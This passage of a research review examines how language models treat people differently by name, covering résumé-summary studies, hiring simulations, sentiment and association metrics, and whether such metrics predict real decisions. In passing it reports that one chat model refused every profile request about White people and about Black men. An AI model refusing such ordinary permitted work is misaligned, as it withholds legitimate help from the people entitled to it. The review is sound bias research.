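Smith and Williams ran an early test of this kind in *Hi, my name is Martha* (2021), before ChatGPT's release. They studied BlenderBot, a dialogue model that Facebook had trained on Reddit discussions and then on conversations meant to teach it empathy and a consistent personality. They let two copies of the model talk to each other for twelve turns. Each copy received a short invented biography, and the first speaker always opened with "Hi! My name is [NAME]." Only the name and the randomly chosen biographies varied.

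Smith and Williams looked for words that came up more often after women's names or after men's. They also used a classifier to guess from each later line whether the first speaker had a woman's or a man's name. If the name made no difference to the conversation, the classifier would be right half the time. Neither method measures sentiment.

It was right 51.4 per cent of the time in about 920,000 conversations by the largest model, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The effect was stronger for names that belong almost entirely to one sex. The overused words included "mom", "waitress", "mall" and "fashion" after women's names, and "salesman", "finance", "poker" and "engineering" after men's names.

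The effect didn't grow steadily with model size, although Smith and Williams concluded that larger models are more biased. The largest model did have the strongest effect, but the 400-million-parameter version was right 50.2 per cent of the time, less often than the 90-million-parameter version, at 50.6 per cent.

The second speaker's first reply also depended on the race the name suggested. Of the replies containing "real name", 96 per cent followed Black names. "Pretty name" also appeared most often after Black names, and "interesting name" after Asian ones. A sentiment scorer would probably rate "That's a pretty name" as friendly, and its score would not show that the model treats some names as curiosities.

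Again, a single name distorted a group's figure. The phrase "that name" followed White names 92 per cent of the time, mainly because BlenderBot gave an odd reply, in all capitals, to anyone called Martha.

Smith and Williams then trained the largest model further on its own conversations, with the first speaker's name replaced at random. The classifier's accuracy fell to 50.15 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent after the same training without new names. But the training had little effect when the first speaker mentioned gender directly, as in "Hi! I am an elderly woman." In those conversations, accuracy fell from 52.9 to 52.3 per cent, and training without new names lowered it nearly as much.

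### Profiles from names and from labels

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four chat models from 2024 for a 200-word description of a person that covered their job, social class, religion, politics, sexual orientation and appearance. Some prompts gave only a first name, such as Juan, and others gave a label, such as "a Hispanic man". For each racial group, the models wrote 50 profiles from ten names and 50 from two labels, one for men and one for women.

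The table shows the median sentiment of the profiles on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | Prompt | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Name | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Label | all refused | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | Name | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | Label | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Name | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
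| Llama 3.1 70B | Label | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Command R+ | Name | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Command R+ | Label | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

With labels, texts about Black people were the most positive in three of the four models, and in Command R+ they came second to texts about Hispanic people. With names, the groups were much closer together. The scores within a group typically had a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the difference between two medians of 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.015. Most racial gaps for names are no more than twice that. The lower score for Asian names in Llama stands out more, but with only ten names per group, one or two unusual names could have caused it.

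The evidence for a gender gap is stronger, because Wang and colleagues used 100 names and 500 texts for each sex. Texts about women scored 0.03 higher than texts about men in GPT-4o mini and Command R+, far more than chance would produce. The gap was 0.01 in Llama and zero in Claude.

The racial comparison between names and labels is flawed because the White names and the label "White" evidently suggested different people. Depending on the model, between 72 and 82 per cent of the profiles for the White names described a Jewish person, and 24 per cent of Llama's were about rabbis. The names came from babies born in New York City between 2011 and 2016, and the researchers picked those used most exclusively by one group, so many of the White names were probably typical of the city's Orthodox Jewish families. When GPT-4o mini got the label "White" instead, all 50 of its profiles described Christians.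 The type of cue alone therefore can't explain the difference in tone.

### Why a positive gap isn't proof of fairness

A higher sentiment score for Black people isn't enough to show that a model isn't prejudiced against them. GPT-4o mini's profiles show that a text can be positive and still stereotype the person it describes. A gap in either direction can also be seen as unequal treatment, and the model's profiles of White people were less positive than those of every other group.

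All 50 of GPT-4o mini's profiles of people labelled Black were about community organisers, social workers, teachers or outreach coordinators. For people labelled Asian, 92 per cent were about software engineers. The model also described 14 per cent of the Black people as lower-class, but none of the White people. Sentiment scores may not reveal that the model gives a whole group a narrow range of jobs, because an admiring profile of a community organiser may score higher than a bland one of a marketing manager.

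Claude's score of 0.21 for Black people, the highest in the table, comes from an even narrower set of texts. Each score averages only the texts a model agreed to write, and Claude refused every prompt about a Black man. That left 25 texts about Black women, 20 of whom were neurosurgeons. Wang and colleagues' own table gives Claude's sentiment for White people as 0.00, but this is a placeholder, because Claude refused all of those prompts too.

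Reference letters have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI-written letters more often credited men with leadership and ability, and women with communal qualities. All of these are compliments, so their sentiment scores might not differ, but an employer looking for a manager might well prefer the man's letter.

### Stories in which everyone gets along

In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) searched for any trait that a model attaches to one group more than to others, instead of using sentiment as the main measure. They asked three small chat models for stories of up to ten sentences, each set in one of 87 places, such as a school. Some stories had one character and others had two from different groups.

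Pan and colleagues changed the prompts for stories with two characters because the characters often cooperated, supported each other or settled conflicts amicably, which could hide less favourable traits. In one new version they asked for both good and bad experiences, and in another they asked for conflict or disappointment and discouraged happy endings.

A separate language model then listed each character's main traits, and the researchers merged those with similar meanings. For a trait $Y$ and a group $A$, they calculated

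$$S(Y,A) = \frac{n_A(Y) - \min_B n_B(Y)}{N_A}$$

where $n_A(Y)$ is the number of characters from group $A$ with the trait, $N_A$ is the number of characters from that group, and the minimum is the lowest count in any other group. They kept a trait if this score was above zero, the differences between groups were statistically significant, and the trait wasn't part of the group's definition. Because the formula compares a group only with the lowest of the others, one trait can count for several groups. In stories about law and policy, for example, "anxious" counted for both White and Asian characters.

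With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the ordinary prompts produced 277 associations for women and 167 for men, while the negative prompts produced 524 and 329. The number didn't rise for every group, although Pan and colleagues describe the rise as consistent. It fell slightly for Asian characters, from 684 to 674, and for Middle Eastern ones, from 655 to 643. The content of the associations also changed, with traits such as "struggles to communicate" becoming more common for Asian and Black characters.

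Telling a model to write a story that goes badly is a fair way to compare groups, since the instruction is the same for all of them. The stories show which troubles the model gives to which people, but not how often it would write about such troubles if asked only for a story.

### Nearly a million résumé summaries

Companies already use language models to summarise résumés. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four chat models summarise job applications and checked whether the applicant's name changed the summary. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 32B, all from 2024.

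The researchers built 1,073 résumés from career histories in a dataset based on real ones, and described each job with standard task statements from the US Department of Labor. They matched each résumé with three real job advertisements. They made eight versions of each application, for men and women with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names. The 320 first names, 40 per group, came from voter and mortgage records. White applicants all had the surname Schwartz, Black applicants Washington, Hispanic applicants Vazquez and Asian applicants Yang.

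The instructions asked for exactly four sentences. The first three could use only facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience suited the job. The models had to write "the applicant" and "they" instead of the name. The first name was missing from 99.6 per cent of the summaries, so it could hardly affect the scores.

The models wrote every summary twice with the same name, at temperature 0. Even at this setting, small numerical differences in the computation can change a word, which then changes the rest of the text. The difference between the two runs served as the noise floor. In all, the experiment produced 982,656 summaries.

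The name made almost no difference by the usual measure. The summaries had an average VADER score between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the model, on a scale from −1 to 1. The largest difference between any two of the eight groups was below 0.01.

VADER is less sensitive to small differences in text that is already positive. Adding one word rated 2 would raise a neutral text's score from 0 to 0.46, but would raise a score of 0.70 only to 0.83. Even so, a gap of 0.01 would correspond to one such extra word in every thirteen summaries, which no reader would notice.

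The choice of words did depend on the name. To compare two texts, Nghiem and colleagues divided the number of words they share by the number of different words in both together:

$$J(T_1, T_2) = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}$$

Two identical texts score 1. In the three open models, pairs of summaries for different names scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower than pairs for the same name, depending on the sentence. In GPT-4o mini, the difference was at most 0.01.

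### Large shifts in both directions

The researchers then used a classifier to rate the agency of the fourth sentence, which evaluates the applicant. Agency here means how far the sentence presents the applicant as someone who takes initiative and leads. They counted a shift in this rating as large if it exceeded 95 per cent of the differences between two runs with the same name. By definition, 5 per cent of same-name pairs have a large shift, so a ratio of 2 in the table means that 10 per cent of name swaps had one. The swap figures for each model are for the two groups with the highest ratio.

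| Model | Average change, same name | Average change, name swap | Ratio of large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.025 | 0.048 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.036 | 0.063 | 1.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.054 | 0.077 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.079 | 0.081 | 1.06 |

GPT-4o mini has the best ratio, even though its sentences changed more than any other model's when the name changed, because they changed almost as much when the name stayed the same.

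The large shifts had no consistent direction. In Gemma, the pair with the highest ratio was Asian men and White women. The Asian man got a much more agentic sentence in 4.6 per cent of the swaps, and the White woman did in 5.0 per cent. The average difference was 0.001. Nghiem and colleagues call this pattern symmetric instability, meaning that the evaluation changes when the name changes but neither group regularly benefits. They contrast it with directional bias, where one group tends to do better and a comparison of averages can detect the difference.

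It is less clear how much the large shifts matter to a reader. In one example, Llama evaluated the same candidate for a chief executive's job under two names. The sentence for an Asian woman included "the ability to direct staff" and scored 0.08 for agency, while the one for a Black man included "staff management" and scored 0.90. Most people would see little difference between these phrases, so some of the instability may come from the classifier.

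The noise floor is also lenient. Running the same prompt twice at temperature 0 often gives identical text, and Gemma's agency score didn't change in 77 per cent of cases. Any edit to the prompt might therefore cause more change than a rerun. Comparing two names from the same group would have been a stricter test, and so would a harmless rewording of the prompt, the baseline that Yang and colleagues proposed.

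Nghiem and colleagues found some evidence that race matters. Swaps between a man and a woman of the same race were usually less likely to cause large shifts than swaps that changed both race and sex. But applicants of the same race shared a surname, so same-race swaps replaced one word of the prompt while the others replaced two. The design therefore can't separate the effect of race from the effect of changing an extra word.

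### Simulated hiring decisions

To find out whether such differences could affect a decision, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and Gemma act as hiring managers. Each model rated how well an applicant suited the job from 1 to 10, for 5,000 sets of eight versions. It saw either the original résumé with the name, the whole summary, or only the summary's evaluative fourth sentence.

They then supposed that an employer accepts everyone with a score of at least 6. If $k$ of the eight versions pass, the share of pairs with different outcomes is

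$$F = \frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

since eight versions make 28 pairs. If three versions pass, for example, 15 of the 28 pairs contain one accepted and one rejected applicant. Here are the results for summaries written by Gemma.

| Judge | Text it read | Average gap between highest and lowest score | Sets with a gap of 2 or more (%) | Pairs with different outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
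| GPT-4o mini | Fourth sentence | 0.74 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 0.71 | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 8.3 | 4.4 |

When the judges read only the evaluative sentence, the gap between the best and worst version grew by 40 per cent with one judge and doubled with the other. Large gaps became about two and a half times as common. When they read the whole summary, the results were close to those for the résumé, presumably because the factual sentences made the scores more consistent. But the evaluative sentence still had some influence. In the tenth of sets where its agency varied most between names, GPT-4o mini's scores for the whole summary differed by 2 or more points 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent in the other sets.

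When GPT-4o mini read the résumés, it gave Black and Hispanic women 5.66 on average and White men 5.50. With the summaries, group averages differed by at most 0.04, which isn't surprising because the summaries didn't contain the name. An auditor who compared only these averages would miss that some applicants would have had a different result under another name.

Nghiem and colleagues consider this unfair even if no group is disadvantaged, because a name shouldn't affect anyone's chances. But their simulation doesn't show how much of the variation the name causes, because they didn't have the judges score eight summaries written for the same name, which would also have differed somewhat. If rerunning the model with the same name changes the outcome as often as changing the name does, the employer's tool is unreliable, but not because of the names.

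Their analysis suggests that randomness plays a large part. Between 72 and 88 per cent of the sets with a large shift between names also had a large shift between two runs with the same name. They conclude that a name swap mostly amplifies differences in applications whose evaluations were already unstable. As a simple safeguard, an employer can therefore generate each summary twice and have a person review the applications where the two versions disagree. This doesn't require knowing or guessing anyone's race.

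### How ChatGPT responds to its users' names

Researchers wrote the prompts for all of these experiments. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, provides the closest evidence from everyday use. It used a large collection of real conversations to study whether ChatGPT responds differently to users with different names. Users can reveal their names when they ask for help with an email, for example, and ChatGPT can store the names for later conversations.

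OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary for the general public, describes a test in which researchers kept the request identical and changed only the user's name. They counted only differences in the responses that reflected a harmful stereotype, since OpenAI wants ChatGPT to adapt to users' preferences. A second language model compared the responses so that no person had to read private conversations, and the researchers checked its judgements against separate human ratings.

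According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, the highest rate of gender bias was about 2 per cent, for stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models generally had lower rates, although the memory feature seemed to raise them. Bias rates for names associated with different ethnic groups were between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Creative tasks produced the most bias for both gender and ethnicity. A test that asks only for stories may therefore overstate how often names matter in other uses.

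Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would be a thousand responses in every million. The rates also depend on what the second model classifies as a harmful stereotype. Chat models that rate texts can themselves be biased about names, as Törnberg's experiment showed, so the comparison with human ratings is essential.

Eloundou and colleagues also found that training after the initial text-prediction stage, including reinforcement learning, substantially reduced harmful stereotypes. OpenAI has since made the test part of its safety reporting, and the system card published with GPT-5.6 has a section on first-person fairness.

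OpenAI's test uses the name of the person asking, whereas a prompt such as "Donald is a" names the person to be described. A model could treat users called Lakisha and Emily exactly alike and still write a less flattering story about a character called Lakisha than about one called Emily. OpenAI's low rates therefore don't rule out the kind of bias that name-completion tests measure.

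## Whether negative completions predict unfair treatment

A company that runs a name-completion test usually wants to know how the model will treat people in its own product, where it may rank applicants or answer customers. The test records only how the model continues the opening words of a sentence. Whether a negativity score can warn of unfair treatment therefore depends on its construct validity, which is how well it measures what its users say it measures. Researchers can assess this by checking whether the score agrees with other measures of the same bias, whether it predicts behaviour in real tasks, and whether a difference in scores amounts to a harm.

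Random noise makes the first two checks harder. If a share $R_x$ of the variance in one measure is real, and a share $R_y$ in the other, the correlation to expect is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Probably between one sixth and one half of the variation in GPT2-small's name scores reflects real differences between names, and the rest is noise. Even if the true scores correlated perfectly with an outcome measured without error, the expected correlation for the measured scores would be only about 0.4 to 0.7. A weak correlation can therefore result from noise in the scores, even if what they measure is relevant to the outcome.

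### Do measures of the same bias agree?

Most of the evidence comes from association tests, which measure how closely a model links words for a group with words for a quality. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For a word $w$, a set of pleasant words $A$ and a set of unpleasant words $B$, it computes

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

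The cosine is higher when two words have more similar embeddings. To compare two sets of names, $X$ and $Y$, the test subtracts the average $s$ of one set from that of the other and divides by the standard deviation over all the names:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

If $X$ contains European-American names and $Y$ African-American ones, a positive $d$ means the model links the European-American names more closely with pleasant words. This is similar to a group gap in sentiment, except that the model generates no text.

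Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, repeated this comparison with versions of WEAT for newer models. For ELMo, an early language model, an earlier study had published a score of −0.38, which would mean that the model favoured African-American names. Husse and Spitz got 0.37, which reversed the apparent bias, and traced the difference to a coding error that had retrieved the representations of characters instead of words. With the same method, GPT-2 scored 0.38, while two later models, OPT and BLOOM, scored −0.18 and −0.29, which may reflect real differences between the models.

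Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* that the sentence around the word also affects bias measurements for gender and professions. They tested whether different sentence templates ranked 20 random subsets of a list of professions in the same order of bias. The templates were supposed to be neutral, but the correlations between them were often very weak. "There is the [WORD]" and "The [WORD] is there" even had a slight negative correlation. The results were more stable when the researchers used the model's representation of the inserted word alone instead of the whole sentence.

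### From word associations to errors in applications

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) used hundreds of trained models to test whether reducing bias in word embeddings makes the applications built on them fairer, as researchers had mostly assumed until then. They made embeddings with two common programs, word2vec and fastText, and varied the bias either by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart in the finished embeddings.

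They then used these embeddings to build systems for two tasks, coreference resolution and hate speech detection. Coreference resolution means working out whom a pronoun refers to, and a system is biased if, for example, it fails more often when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does. A hate speech detector is biased if it misses more abuse aimed at one group or wrongly flags more harmless messages about it.

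WEAT predicted these errors only under narrow conditions. In coreference resolution, it had a moderate positive correlation with the errors for word2vec embeddings and no significant correlation for fastText embeddings. In English hate speech detection, it correlated positively with the gap in missed abuse when the researchers adjusted the embeddings after training, and negatively when they changed the training text.

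The part of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' study closest to a name-completion test used Spanish names. They compared names typical of migrants and of non-migrants with pleasant and unpleasant words, then measured how well the system detected abuse of migrants. They found no overall relationship between the two measures. That may be partly because people on Twitter usually mention each other by username, so given names were scarce in the data.

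Later studies suggest that an association test predicts errors better when it closely matches the task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with test words taken from the tasks themselves. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference resolution but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in coreference accuracy ($F_1$). *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure that had correlated strongly with errors when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When the bias measure used a different dataset, $r^2$ was 0.025 (a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.16).

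In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 language models and found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures did not necessarily correlate, even after correction for noisy data and mismatches between the measures.

Delobelle and colleagues also compared association measures with bias in a practical task, in which five models similar to BERT predicted people's professions from their biographies. They measured this bias as the difference between men and women in the share of correct predictions. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with this difference, while other measures correlated less strongly. With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so this experiment could neither establish nor rule out a moderate relationship.

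### Short stubs and longer texts

A name-completion test scores text the model has written, so results about embeddings may not apply to it. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, used a stub much closer to "[NAME] is a". They gave chat models an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and compared the probabilities that the next word would be a male word ("he", "boy") or a female one ("she", "girl"). They used 20 occupations held mostly by women and 20 mostly by men.

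Let $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ be the male and female shares for occupation $o$, and let $O$ be the number of occupations. The researchers calculated three scores:

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |p_o^m - p_o^f|, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^m - p_o^f)$$

$$\text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^s - p_o^a)$$

In the stereotype score, $p_o^s$ is the share for the sex that holds the job more often, and $p_o^a$ is the share for the other sex. Despite the name, a higher neutrality score means the model is further from an even split.

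They then asked for three kinds of longer text: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation, a profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a short passage for an English learner. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation for each task. The researchers classified the texts as male or female by their pronouns and calculated the same three scores. The table shows the rank correlations between the short test and each longer task across seven models.

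| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. The longer tasks didn't predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A model that gives men and women similar roles in bedtime stories may not do so in user profiles.

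With seven models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so correlations of 0.54 and 0.57 could reflect a useful relationship that the study was too small to confirm. Lum and colleagues also point out that, in nine comparisons, the model with the best score on the short test never had the best score on the corresponding longer task. Picking models at random would give one or two matches on average, but none about a quarter of the time. The stub is also awkward. "He" or "girl" seldom follows "accountant is", so the test probably compares two very small probabilities.

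The study did not use given names or sentiment scores. Lum and colleagues suggest that similar research could combine names associated with race with judgements of employees' performance.

### A more successful association measure

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, report much stronger relationships between associations and what a model writes. Their measure starts with a prompt such as "These words are associated: [WORD] and". For each word $v$ in a fixed list $C$, the model computes a raw score $z(v,t)$ for how well $v$ would continue the prompt containing the word $t$. RPAM turns these scores into relative probabilities:

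$$p(v,t) = \frac{\exp z(v,t)}{\sum_{u\in C}\exp z(u,t)}$$

The model's pleasantness score for a word comes from comparing the word's average $p$ for pleasant words, such as "rainbow", with its average $p$ for unpleasant ones, such as "cancer". For GPT-2, with one version of the prompt, dividing by the total over the list raised the scores' correlation with people's ratings of words from 0.02 to 0.85.

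Hodel and colleagues then had the models rate or classify the same material in their output. They measured agreement by rank correlation for the word ratings and by $F_1$ for the film reviews, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Task | Agreement with RPAM | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Rate the pleasantness of words from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 0.74 | 0.93 |
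| GPT-2, trained further on film reviews | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These results don't contradict those of Lum and colleagues, because that study examined whether a short test ranks models in the same order as a longer task, while Hodel and colleagues compared hundreds of words or sentences within one model. Hodel and colleagues' tasks also prompt the model almost directly for the quality that RPAM measures, whereas a bedtime story differs from "accountant is" in length, purpose and wording.

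Ratings are also easier to predict for items that differ widely. A measure that separates "rainbow" from "cancer" might be too coarse to separate Emily from Lakisha. Hodel and colleagues did use names in their association tests, and all three models linked European-American names with pleasant words more closely than they did African-American names. But the researchers didn't have the models write anything about people with those names. Neither study therefore tested whether the sentiment of completions after a name predicts anything else.

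### Asking for a decision instead

To test for bias in hiring, a researcher can give a model two applications that differ only in the name. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) summarises two such studies from 2024. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues gave language models hundreds of thousands of employment prompts in *You Gotta Be a Doctor, Lin*, and found that hiring and salary recommendations differed with the name even when the qualifications were identical. An, Acquaye and colleagues found that acceptance of job applicants varied with the race, ethnicity and gender their names suggested, but the pattern depended on the wording of the prompt.

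These results show that names can affect decisions, but they don't show that a negativity score would have identified the names at risk. Testing that would require scoring both completions and decisions for the same names in the same model. No published study appears to have done this for sentiment, although Shwartz and colleagues came close by testing name swaps in question answering. Ladhak and colleagues (2023), whose work Lum and colleagues describe, used the stub "[NAME] is a citizen of" and then checked whether related models gave people the wrong nationality in summaries. Their test starts from a name, but it measures factual errors rather than tone.

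Abdullah X's own experiment is the closest match, though it measures social status instead of sentiment. It uses ten Chilean surnames associated with the upper class, ten common ones, and ten rare ones to check that unusual spelling isn't causing the results. In the association test, eight recent chat models received only a surname and divided 100 points between levels of status, such as more and less prestigious universities. In the decision test, the same models scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The candidates' evidence stayed the same when the surname changed.

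The table gives the difference between upper-class and common surnames. The last column divides the difference in decision scores by their standard deviation.

| Model | Association (points) | Decision score | Standardised decision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | −0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
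| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

The correlation between the association and the decision score is 0.20. The models use the scoring scale very differently, so the standardised column is arguably a better basis for comparison, and there the correlation is about −0.19. Eight models are too few for either figure to be informative. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.59 to 0.79.

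The individual rows are better evidence than the correlation. They show that a strong association with a name doesn't have to produce a biased decision. Gemini gave upper-class surnames 62 more points for high status, yet its decisions hardly changed. For five of the eight models, Abdullah X ruled out an average effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The candidates, however, came with four kinds of relevant evidence. A model may ignore a surname when it has good evidence and rely on it when it has little. The question set BBQ uses the same distinction, with some passages that contain the answer and others that are unclear enough for a model to fall back on a stereotype. A bare stub is like the unclear passages, and so might be a rushed request to summarise a customer from a name and one complaint. Abdullah X had also planned repeated runs and an English version, but cancelled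 them because the project was 35 cents over its budget limit.

A model can also treat names unequally without any visible difference in tone. In the résumé-summary hiring simulation, average sentiment was almost the same for all groups, but some applicants would have had a different result under another name.

### When a difference is a harm

Even a score that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether the behaviour hurts anyone. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues made the best-known version of this criticism in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020). As Lum and colleagues summarise it, researchers used "bias" for anything from stereotypes to unfair distribution of jobs, and often explained only briefly or vaguely why it mattered. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues reviewed popular test sets and found items that confused race with culture or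 nationality, and others with logical or grammatical errors.

Changing only the name in a prompt avoids many of the badly constructed sentences, but not the confusion of categories, because names are poor stand-ins for identity. The older criticism still applies to any study that reports a sentiment gap of, say, 0.03 between two groups of names without explaining who would read the text, who would be affected, and how.

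People can also disagree about whether a difference is a fault. Delobelle and colleagues describe research on a Dutch model in which the researchers counted a general preference for male pronouns as bias, but not a link between a profession and a pronoun. They expected such links because many professions in Dutch have separate words for men and women. A well-known English test instead subtracts the general preference and counts the remaining link as bias.

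*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes a difference between texts from one that follows a stereotype, and both from one that restricts the opportunities a reader sees. The researchers collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, using prompts that varied the storyteller's role and the family's country of origin. They compared stories for a daughter and for a son only where the model, role and country were the same. Words for agency, such as those about taking initiative, were 8.5 per cent more frequent in stories for sons, and words for warmth and relationships were 6.7 per cent less frequent.

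That is a difference, and it follows a stereotype. But more than 98 per cent of the stories for either sex contained both kinds of words, so daughters' stories did not lack agency. Muthukumarana and colleagues say that showing a restriction would require more evidence about how the words function in the stories. The same distinctions apply to names. Lower average sentiment after "Lakisha is a" is a difference, and completions that repeatedly make Lakisha a criminal follow a stereotype. Whether either puts anyone at a disadvantage depends on where the text is used.

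Some researchers still defend simple tests. Hodel and colleagues argue that tests of generated text often need a special dataset for each model and purpose, while an association measure works the same way on many models. Lum and colleagues expect standard tests to remain useful, partly because complicated prompts can hide what a model has learned. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend WEAT for studying bias in human writing, though not for judging whether a model is safe to use.

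### The case of Donald

For example, GPT-2 produced negative completions for the name Donald, probably because the model usually associated the name with Donald Trump. The results of the surname and classifier tests are consistent with this explanation, so the score is credible evidence of grounding, the association of a given name with a particular person. They don't support treating the score as a measure of bias against men or White people.

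Shwartz and colleagues partly met Blodgett and colleagues' demand for a stated harm by giving the example of a screening program that rejects an applicant called Donald. They named a victim and a mechanism but didn't test whether this happens. A résumé for Donald Kowalski, a plumber from Ohio, contains plenty of evidence that he isn't Trump, so a model might write harshly after "Donald is a" and still rate his application fairly.

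Whether the difference is appropriate depends on whom the sentence is about. A negative completion about Trump may repeat common criticism, and forcing it to be as positive as a text about Jake would distort what people have written. The same words are undeserved if the name refers to a neighbour's son. The negativity score averages over both readings, so it can't distinguish fair criticism from undeserved criticism.

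The practical advantages of the completion test are smaller than they look. Sampling completions is cheap, but decision tests can be cheap too. The answers in Abdullah X's main dataset, which covered associations and decisions for eight models, cost $3.08. A completion test also needs no applications with known merits, but it may still depend on human labels, since the sentiment scorer that Shwartz and colleagues used was trained on film reviews labelled by people.

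The best argument for measuring the sentiment of completions is that it can reveal a problem nobody was looking for. An audit built on Bertrand and Mullainathan's names would not have included Donald, because their list contrasts Black and White names and leaves out politicians. Ranking a broader set of names by sentiment picks out Donald, and a decision test can then check whether people with that name are worse off.

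The two tests would be most informative together. A researcher could give one model all 220 names, collect a precise negativity score for each, and have the model rate the same set of applications under every name. This study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.19, whereas a comparison of eight models would need a correlation of about 0.85 for the same chance. The researcher should report the result with and without the politicians' names, since a few names like Donald and Hillary could create a correlation that doesn't hold for the rest.
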